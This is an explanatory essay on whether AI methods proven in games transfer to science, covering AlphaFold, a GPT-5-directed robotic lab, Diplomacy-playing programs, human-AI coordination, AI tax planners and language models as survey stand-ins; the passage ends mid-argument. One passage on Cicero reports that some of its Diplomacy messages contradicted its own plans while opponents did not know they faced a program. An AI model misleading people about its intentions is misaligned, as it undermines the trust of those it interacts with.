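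Knowing the intermediate steps can make a synthesis work. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two intermediate compounds that hardly reacted, because turning into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. After several experiments, the A-Lab's algorithm found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom in the last reaction. The new recipe gave a product that was 75% target. Of the 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues checked, this is the only one for which they listed none of their four types of error.

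The A-Lab had to infer these intermediates by stopping at different temperatures and measuring what had formed. Published procedures usually give the ingredients, the heating and the final product, but not the reactions in between. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab is installing furnaces that will monitor a synthesis as it happens, to collect the data that planners lack.

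## Proteins, automated laboratories and learning from measurement

Biologists have much better records of the shapes of proteins than chemists have of the steps in a synthesis. Over several decades, laboratories measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins and published them in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from these structures to predict a protein's shape, without self-play or a simulator to score its answers. It is therefore poor evidence that the methods that mastered Go carried over to science, though people often cite it as proof. In some newer systems, an AI model also chooses which experiments to run and uses the results to plan the next ones. Both approaches depend on measurement, which is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong.

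### What AlphaFold took from AlphaGo

Fortune (2020) describes documentary footage from the time of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tells David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, that they can solve protein folding: "I am sure we can do that now." Silver later co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaFold as the first scientific result of the confidence that AlphaGo gave the company. But he calls the theorem prover AlphaProof, not AlphaFold, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

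A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Kohli (2026) argues in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that this task suited AI because the number of possible shapes is enormous, the goal is clear and measurable, and training data were plentiful. Go shares the first two advantages, but AlphaZero could generate its own training games, while measuring one protein can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, 100,000 structures would have cost $10 billion.

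### How AlphaFold 2 learned

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made the breakthrough. Its neural network receives the protein's sequence and a set of related sequences from other organisms, which contain clues about the protein's shape. Suppose position 12 in the chain has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, so the two attract. If both charges are reversed in many of the related sequences, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because reversing only one charge would have pushed them apart.

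The network returns coordinates for the protein's atoms, and the training algorithm compares them with a measured structure. It lines up the two structures at each amino acid in turn and computes

error = average over k and i of min(d(k, i), cap)

Here d(k, i) is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i when the two structures are lined up at amino acid k. The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. Training adjusts the network to reduce this error. This is supervised learning, in which every example comes with its answer, so there are no moves, rewards or opponents.

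One part of the training does resemble self-play. An early version of the network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the researchers kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB. They also withheld some of the related sequences so that the new network could not easily reproduce the earlier predictions. Training on the predictions made AlphaFold considerably more accurate, though it already did well with measured structures alone. In Go, the rules determine who won each practice game, but the only check on the predicted structures was the network's own confidence, so a confident mistake would have entered the training data as a correct answer.

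Jumper and colleagues write that simulating the physics of folding had proved very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, because it takes too much computation and the models of protein physics are not accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 uses a physics program only at the end, to correct impossible bond lengths and angles, and this does not make its predictions more accurate. The researchers did build some geometry into the network. For example, it processes amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between any three points must be consistent with one another.

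The main training took about 11 days on 128 chip cores. Most of the time and money behind AlphaFold had gone into the measurements.

### The blind test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests such programs every two years. Laboratories supply structures they have not yet published, and the organisers give entrants only the sequences, so nobody can train on the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. These errors exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, partly because measured structures also contain errors. AlphaFold 2 later had a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer structures with no close relative in its training data.

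In Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult says that protein structure let DeepMind find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no further improvement on single proteins in CASP's 2024 round, probably because most predictions already agree with the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions can now help laboratories correct small mistakes in their measured structures.

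Programs of this kind remain weak where the data are thin:

- AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work with.
- Antibodies are hard to fit to their targets, probably because the two do not share an evolutionary history that shows where they touch. In 2024, a group that did impressively well on such problems still got poor scores on three of eight.
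- On RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, neural networks did no better than traditional methods, and both did very badly without a similar known structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures.
- Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, wrongly gives a shape to 22% of such amino acids in some cases, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*.

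CASP (2026) focused its latest round on several of these weaknesses after the 2024 results suggested that progress had plateaued.

AlphaFold also has trouble with proteins that can take more than one shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* gives the example of Sa1 V90T. AlphaFold 2 predicts one shape when given all the related sequences and another when given a single sequence from a relative that has that other shape. The prediction therefore depends on which related sequences a researcher supplies, although that choice has no effect on how the real protein folds.

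In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) damaged the sequences of 200 proteins and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. They swapped amino acids for very different ones, mostly near the middle of the chain. Even with 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for proteins with a single chain. Nobody measured the altered proteins, so the test cannot show how many of these predictions were wrong. But the researchers also altered 15 proteins that switch folds, changing the parts that experiments had linked to the switch, and AlphaFold 3's predictions mostly stayed the same.

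Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold relies heavily on structures it has memorised. But in their results, proteins with and without close relatives in the training data behaved alike, which fits this explanation poorly. Another possible cause is that the PDB mostly contains proteins that folded well enough for someone to measure, so training on it gives a network few examples of chains that fail to fold.

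General-purpose language models can now predict some protein structures too. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang mentions a benchmark on which they beat the best automated methods from the early CASP rounds, but argues that they do it by recalling what they learned in training.

### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

AlphaFold learned from measurements that people had already chosen and made. In a closed-loop laboratory, a program proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the program uses the results to propose more. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a detailed example in February 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells.

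Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria. A scientist adds DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict. The test protein glows green, so a machine can estimate the yield from the brightness.

GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures, each repeated four times. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then combined the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for about 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next round.

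| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started from general knowledge, with no example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients, many of which GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, analysis tools, a rival laboratory's paper, and better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Results from the fourth round |
| 6 | 128 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

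These 480 plates tested 29,527 mixtures. With additional plates, the project tested about 36,000 in six months.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford had reported in 2025. The saving has two parts, because the cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

Stanford: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 = $698

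GPT-5 and Ginkgo: about $1,283 ÷ 3.04 = $422

The mixture became about 23% cheaper and yielded 27% more protein. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which had accounted for over 90% of the Stanford recipe's cost. GPT-5 probably did not discover that saving, because Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedure, which normally kept the amount of each the same from one mixture to the next. GPT-5 found cheaper combinations of the other ingredients, and they gave a higher yield despite the smaller amounts of extract and DNA.

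The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, better tools and the Stanford paper, and the staff improved the DNA and cell extract. Nobody tested these changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Before GPT-5 had access to the paper, it had already suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in the Stanford recipe, so it was not simply copying.

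GPT-5 also drew general lessons from the data. In the fifth round, mixtures with a large extra dose of a cheap buffer, which keeps acidity stable, had about three times the median yield of mixtures with no extra buffer. Smith and colleagues say such explanations are plausible but need further experiments. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, so those with more buffer may have differed in other ways too.

People still prepared and loaded the ingredients, improved the procedure and tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes. GPT-5 made fundamental design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, it confused units and filled every well with nothing but two sugars.

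Other projects are at an earlier stage. Ginkgo opened its robotic laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with prices from $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Ginkgo will also build a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy, which should be running by 2030. Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers launched Periodic Labs in September 2025 with $300 million and a plan for AI to direct laboratories in a search for new materials, including better superconductors. These plans are not yet evidence that the approach works, and the dispute over the A-Lab's compounds shows that a laboratory's reported successes also need checking.

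### What one trial costs

Trial and error depends on how many trials a learner can afford.

| Trial | Time for a result | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A game of AlphaZero against itself | A tiny fraction of the training time | Millions of games in hours or days |
| One mixture in Ginkgo's laboratory | About a day | About 1,400 mixtures a week |
| Measuring one protein's structure | Months to years | About 100,000 proteins over decades |
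| A Phase 3 clinical trial | Years | One drug |

At Ginkgo's rate, a million mixtures would take about 14 years. Robots can test thousands of mixtures side by side, but a learner needs the results of one round before it can plan the next. AlphaZero's training adjusted its network 700,000 times, while GPT-5 had six rounds. GPT-5 could make progress in so few rounds because it had already learned a great deal of published biochemistry. Some of its mixtures made protein even in the first round, which it designed from that training alone.

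A faster model would not have shortened the project much. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse data and propose experiments, so most of each cycle went to waiting for the reactions. Six cycles of 21 hours would take less than a week, but the robots also had hundreds of plates to process, and people had to order ingredients and fix the procedure.

Clinical trials are far slower because diseases take time to progress and treatments take time to show their effects. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company had found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company seeks approval. Insilico calls the trial the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four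 years if things go well. AI may greatly speed up the search for promising molecules, but a drug developer can't run a million Phase 3 trials to learn which ones work.

### What measurement does not cure

Measurements avoid simulator error but have errors of their own. In Ginkgo's first round, identical mixtures often gave yields that varied by more than 40%. Averaging four copies would halve that variation to about 20%. If 7,500 equally good mixtures each had a random error of 20%, the best of them would appear about 75% better than average by luck alone. The staff improved the ingredients and reduced the typical variation between copies to 17%, which would lower this false advantage to about 32%, again averaging four copies. The usual remedy is to remeasure the top mixtures, as the team did with its best recipes, because a mixture that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again.

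Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the equipment makes the same mistake each time. Some ingredients formed solid particles in their bottles, and the robots dispensed others inaccurately. When the mixture tested differs from the one recorded, the model's conclusions are about a recipe that nobody has tested. When the laboratory was busy, some plates also stayed warm for up to 30 hours, and others had only six hours with shaking. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the actual times and reports of dispensing errors, so it could account for them.

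A measurement can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. GPT-5 searched for recipes that worked in shallow plates, but the headline cost comes from tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest plate yield of the six finalists, at 0.29 grams per litre. Another finalist yielded 0.78 grams per litre in plates but cost $466 a gram in tubes. The plate yields varied widely, so this ranking is uncertain, but a search that relied only on plates could easily have discarded the recipe that was cheapest in tubes. The glowing protein is also a stand-in for the proteins that people want to make. When the team used one of its best recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them, and a second test detected nine.

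In medicine, this kind of mistake can kill people. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, patients who took two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo. A program rewarded for steadier heartbeats would have chosen the same drugs. The researchers found the harm by counting deaths, which took longer and needed far more patients than recording heartbeats.

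Finally, a result may not hold outside the laboratory that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the experiments covered one protein and one production system, and that yields depend on oxygen and the shape of the container. The 40% saving also comes from comparing Ginkgo's measurements with the Stanford laboratory's published figures, so differences between the laboratories may account for some of it. Jewett, whose record the new recipe beat, nevertheless called the work "a pretty big deal". The recipe is now on sale, so other laboratories can test whether it works as well with their own equipment.

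## Diplomacy, tax policy and domains that contain people

People learn, copy one another and change their plans when the rules change, whereas a recipe for making proteins works the same way whether or not anyone has published it. A simulator of people therefore needs a model of how they choose, even if everything else in it is exact. A program can contain all the rules of the board game Diplomacy, for example, and still lack information that a player needs.

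### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. On each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. Players rarely get far without such support, and it counts only if it matches the other unit's order. Players negotiate between turns in the standard game, but in the "no-press" version they communicate only through their moves.

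In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. Its learning loop resembles AlphaZero's, but in Diplomacy a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions and all players move at once. A network therefore proposes a small set of actions for each player, and the search looks for an equilibrium among them.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. After a correction for luck, the average was 78%. However, an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of the time.

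The seven-player game went differently. A draw splits the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. The researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another:

| One player | Six opponents | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
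| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run played alone |
| Self-play that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot is only a stand-in for people. A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a tournament in which a retrained DORA played with humans. Its average score was 13% over 50 games, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. That is a mediocre result for a method that had beaten top players in the two-player game.

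### How self-play settles on a convention

A small game shows what can go wrong. Two allies can attack in the north or in the south. Either attack needs both armies, and each ally has to choose without knowing the other's choice. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Ally goes north | Ally goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Go north** | 1 | 0 |
| **Go south** | 0 | 1 |

If the ally goes north with probability q, going north earns q on average and going south earns 1 − q. North is better whenever q is above one half. The game therefore has two stable equilibria, one in which both always go north and one in which both always go south.

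In self-play, both sides start near q = 0.5. If they go north slightly more often at first, going north scores slightly higher on average, and training increases q until both always go north. The program then scores 1 in every game against itself. But if human players go south 90% of the time, it averages 0.1 with them, while a program that always goes south averages 0.9.

More self-play would not help, because the program already gets the highest possible reward in its own games. The rules treat north and south alike, so the program can't learn from the simulator which one people prefer. Not knowing what people prefer does no harm in chess, where a minimax strategy is safe against any opponent, but there is no such guarantee in seven-player Diplomacy. The two DORA runs that did badly against each other fit this explanation, since each seems to have developed its own conventions.

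Diplomacy's rules determine the next state from all seven players' orders, but each player writes only their own. So the result of a player's orders also depends on six other people. Self-play replaces those people with copies of the learner, which may be poor models of them.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

Starting self-play from human games helps, as the table shows, but the program can drift away from human play as training continues. Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues built for the 2022 tournament, instead penalises departures from human play throughout. Let τ be a policy that imitates people, and let u(π) be the expected score of a policy π. The program maximises

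u(π) − λD(π‖τ)

D is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favours moves that people seldom make. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given set of opponents, the best policy then gives each action a the probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people go north 10% of the time, but north is actually worth 0.2 more than south. With λ = 1, the program goes north 12% of the time, almost like a person. With λ = 0.1 it does so 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 practically always. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of λ values, from more conventional to more calculating, and used a low value for its own moves.

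The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among those who played at least five games. The margins of error were too wide to show that either version was better than the best human players.

Cicero, published the same year, plays the full game with negotiation. Self-play from scratch would not have worked here, because two copies of a program would almost certainly not invent English, even if they invented a code that worked perfectly between them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes using records of 125,261 human games, 40,408 of them with dialogue. A language model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. A separate planning program predicted the other players' moves from the board and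 the conversation, and chose Cicero's moves.

The planning program learned the value of positions through self-play with the same kind of penalty. Simulating conversations in every practice game would have taken too much computation, so the researchers relied on the imitation policy, which had learned from moves people made after talking to one another.

Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players did not know that they were facing a program, even though some of its messages contradicted its plans. This may be because turns lasted only five minutes and people make similar mistakes.

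General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France against six copies of one small language model. This setup makes it convenient to compare models, but it doesn't show how well they would play with people.

### Sharing a kitchen

Diplomacy mixes rivalry with cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) focused on cooperation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, and began by contrasting it with competition in two small games. In the competitive game, a program that assumes the other player is perfect expects to earn 3, and gets 7 if its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 but gets only 1 if its partner makes a mistake. The assumption is therefore safe in the competitive game but can greatly lower the program's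 score in the cooperative one.

They then built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks try to serve as many soups as they can, each time putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, and serving it on a plate. For each of five kitchens, the researchers collected about 16 recordings of pairs of people playing. They trained one imitation of a human cook on half of the recordings and another on the rest. Some agents learned only with copies of themselves or other agents. Another began by practising with copies of itself and gradually switched to practising with the first human imitation.

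The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the second imitation, which no agent had trained with. One of them always used the top pot, and when its partner filled the bottom one, it stood waiting for soup and never got any. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents moved as if everyone would walk the same way round, and they kept bumping into anyone who did not.

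Sixty people then played with the agents. The agent that had practised with a human imitation did better than the others in three of the kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them. The imitation could not adapt, so the simulated test made self-play look worse than it was.

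Human data may not have been the only reason for the improvement. An imitation of a person behaves less predictably than a copy of the agent, so it also exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation was unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a self-play agent on many different kitchens.

Later work gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the convention from ordinary self-play suited only half of the situations where the convention mattered. People scored higher with the new agent than with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained an agent with a varied population of self-play partners. The paper, which includes a test with 73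 people, reports better cooperation than with earlier methods.

So self-play may be enough when training can cover most of the conventions people use. That is plausible for walking round a kitchen counter, but much less so for a language.

### Simulated workers and learned taxes

In Diplomacy and Overcooked, researchers have to model only the other players. To simulate an economy, they also have to decide what work, trade and income consist of. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small economy in which four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses in return for coins. Each worker learns by reinforcement to maximise

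u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins, L is the labour done so far, and η is a constant that makes each additional coin worth less than the last. Workers differ in how much they earn from a house. Nobody programmed them to specialise, but the less skilled learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

A planner, which also learns by reinforcement, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year. The program then divides the revenue equally among the workers. In some experiments, the planner's reward is productivity times equality. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. If a new tax raised equality from 0.5 to 0.6 but cut total income from 1,000 coins to 900, the reward would rise from 500 to 540.

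Two-level learning like this is unstable, because a change in taxes changes the best way to work, which in turn changes the best taxes. The researchers therefore phased in the costs of labour and then taxes. They also began with largely random tax rates, so that the workers had learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner settled on one.

Their main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It requires the elasticity of income, e, which is roughly the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. In its simplest form, the formula gives the top tax rate that raises the most revenue:

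top rate = 1/(1 + a·e)

The number a measures how quickly very high incomes thin out. If a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 36%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 14%, so a government that misjudges how people respond will set a very different top rate.

In an economy where everyone makes a single decision, Saez's formula gives the right taxes, and the planner learned almost the same ones. In the larger economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on a measure that gives more weight to poorer workers. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, also reports gains of 8.6% and 2% with ten workers.

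The 2021 version attributes much of the planner's advantage over Saez's formula to trade. When taxes on the best builder rise, that worker buys less wood and stone, so the gatherers earn less even though their own tax rates have not changed. The formula does not account for this effect. A standard regression on the simulated incomes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula performs best with a value of about 3. The comparison used the best-performing value, so the planner's advantage does not come from a bad elasticity estimate.

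The workers also learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their tax. The planner still outperformed the alternatives, because it had learned alongside workers who did this.

### What happened when people paid the taxes

The first version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported a 16% gain over Saez's formula in simulation and also tested a learned tax schedule on people. Participants played online in groups of four and earned real money. The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use. They also divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

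On equality times productivity, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's schedule and significantly better than no taxes. On a measure that gives more weight to poorer players, it beat Saez's, US federal rates and no taxes. This is encouraging, since nobody had retrained the schedule for people.

The 16% gain did not appear in this test, but the test was a poor way to find out whether it would carry over. The researchers had picked a single fixed schedule, which even in simulation was only competitive with Saez's. They had also removed trade, which later turned out to explain much of the planner's advantage.

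Some people also blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people having no responses beyond those in the model. The simulated workers could not hide income or move abroad, for example. Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are not meant for real economies.

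### A rule that people voted for

DeepMind researchers built their simulated people from human behaviour instead. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which each of four players receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it back to the players according to a rule. If everyone gets an equal share, each coin a player contributes returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to that player, so players are tempted to contribute nothing.

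Unequal starting amounts make it harder to find a popular rule. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three start with 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three simple rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | The rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
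| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Paying players by the number of coins they contributed preserves the rich player's advantage, which the poorer majority dislikes. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, notes that more equal rules discourage the rich player from contributing further, because they pass that player's contributions to the others. With the third rule, the rich player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5.

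The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A reinforcement learning agent then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played under the resulting rule, and the researchers used their data to improve the virtual players before searching again.

The learned rule is close to the third one in the table, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. In the final tests, people played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to use again. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed, and 54.5% against payment by the fraction contributed. When starting amounts were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over payment by the fraction contributed.

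One experiment tested how much the human data mattered. The researchers trained a second rule in the same way, but with virtual players that learned to maximise their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human behaviour, even though the second rule favoured the poorer majority. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well, so the simpler model of people was good enough in that case.

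People did not easily find a better rule themselves. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes training 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund as referees, and paying them for each vote they won. A new group of 244 people preferred the learned rule to these referees by 63.3% to 36.7%.

Unlike the AI Economist's simulated gains, these votes are direct evidence of what people preferred. But the participants were choosing between rules for a ten-round game with small stakes. They could not lobby against a rule or spend years finding ways around it.

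### When a policy changes the behaviour behind it

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behaviour are unreliable for predicting the effects of new policies, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy in force. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

Inflation provides a simple example. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

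y = c(p − pᵉ)

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, p is inflation, pᵉ is expected inflation and c is 0.5. For years everyone expects inflation of 2%, so whenever inflation reaches 4%, output rises by 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1%. A statistician who has only records of inflation and output will find a reliable relation between them, and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4%. But once people expect 4%, the gain becomes 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The statistician described the past correctly, but the relation held only while people didn't expect the higher inflation.

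When a government acts on a model of people, the action can make the model wrong, because people may react by changing what they do. More data from the years under the old policy would not reveal this problem. A bound on simulator error does not solve it either, because an error that was small under the old policy may be large under the new one. A chemist's simulator may also be wrong about a new crystal, but the crystal does not change its behaviour in response to the search.

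Zheng and colleagues state that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers learn new behaviour whenever taxes change. This answers the objection to extrapolating from past behaviour, since the workers' response to a new tax comes from their goals and options, not from old tax records. But it only helps with real policy if those goals and options resemble people's. Koster and colleagues trained a rule on self-interested players who also adapted to it, but the rule failed with unequal groups because the players lacked this resemblance.

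Virtual players that imitate people reproduce quirks that a model of rational workers leaves out, but they learned those quirks under earlier rules. A search for better rules will tend to move away from the earlier ones, toward rules where the imitation is least reliable. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by trying new rules on people and retraining the virtual players on the results. Governments can seldom do the same with a national tax system, because an experiment may take years and people may behave differently if they know it is temporary.

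### Language models in place of survey respondents

Researchers can also simulate people with large language models by describing a person to the model and asking how that person would answer a question. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) explains the appeal. A model can give thousands of answers at once at almost no cost, so researchers could run experiments faster and cover more conditions and groups of people. They could also test a badly worded question or an unpleasant policy without involving human participants.

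Accuracy depends heavily on what one measures. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model gave the same answers as the participants on about 69% of questions from the General Social Survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%.

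A high accuracy figure can exaggerate how well a model predicts differences between individuals. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without identifying anyone who would answer no. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with language-model "twins" on 164 outcomes from 19 studies, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's answers and the twin's. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person do not solve this problem.

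Some purposes also require more than a correct average. If half of a population strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, a model that simulates everyone as neutral gets the average right but every individual's view wrong. *Beyond Averages* (2026) therefore evaluates models on the whole distribution of answers.

Models do much better at predicting the average effect of an experiment. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that had not yet been published, so the model could not have remembered the results. A researcher with 50 ideas for a public health message could use such predictions to choose five to test on people. Newer models may be more accurate for both averages and individuals.

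Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would be perfect, but a government relying on the predictions might pay for a programme whose benefits did not cover its costs. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* tested for this kind of error by using language models to repeat an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI system's opinion of them. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results and how the conditions interacted, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

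The Lucas critique applies here too, since language models learn mostly from records of how people have already behaved. They may still predict how people will respond to a new policy better than a regression would, because their training data describes many old policies and the ways people got around them. To test this, researchers would have to record a model's predictions before a policy takes effect and compare them with what people then do.

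## Arguments for and against expecting the same success in science

An AI tax planner trained on unrealistic simulated workers may give bad advice about real taxes and still have learned to plan well. People who expect AI's success in games to carry over to science may therefore mean a system's findings, the method that trained it, or the abilities it learned, and each expectation rests on a different argument.

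### Findings, methods and abilities

The argument about findings is:

1. Whatever a system finds in a simulator follows from the simulator's rules.
2. In the respects that matter, those rules match the world.
3. So whatever the system finds also holds in the world.

The argument that success in simulation will carry over to the world applies only to simulators of the thing under study. Nobody expects AlphaGo's 37th move to be useful in chemistry, for example. Simulated results held up in the photon experiments that laboratories later built, but not for the ordered crystals that the A-Lab tried to make, so the argument has to be judged separately for each simulator.

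The argument about the training method is:

1. Search and reinforcement learning have beaten the best human results where a checker could score a great many attempts.
2. Scientific problems can have such checkers too.
3. So the same kind of training will produce discoveries in science.

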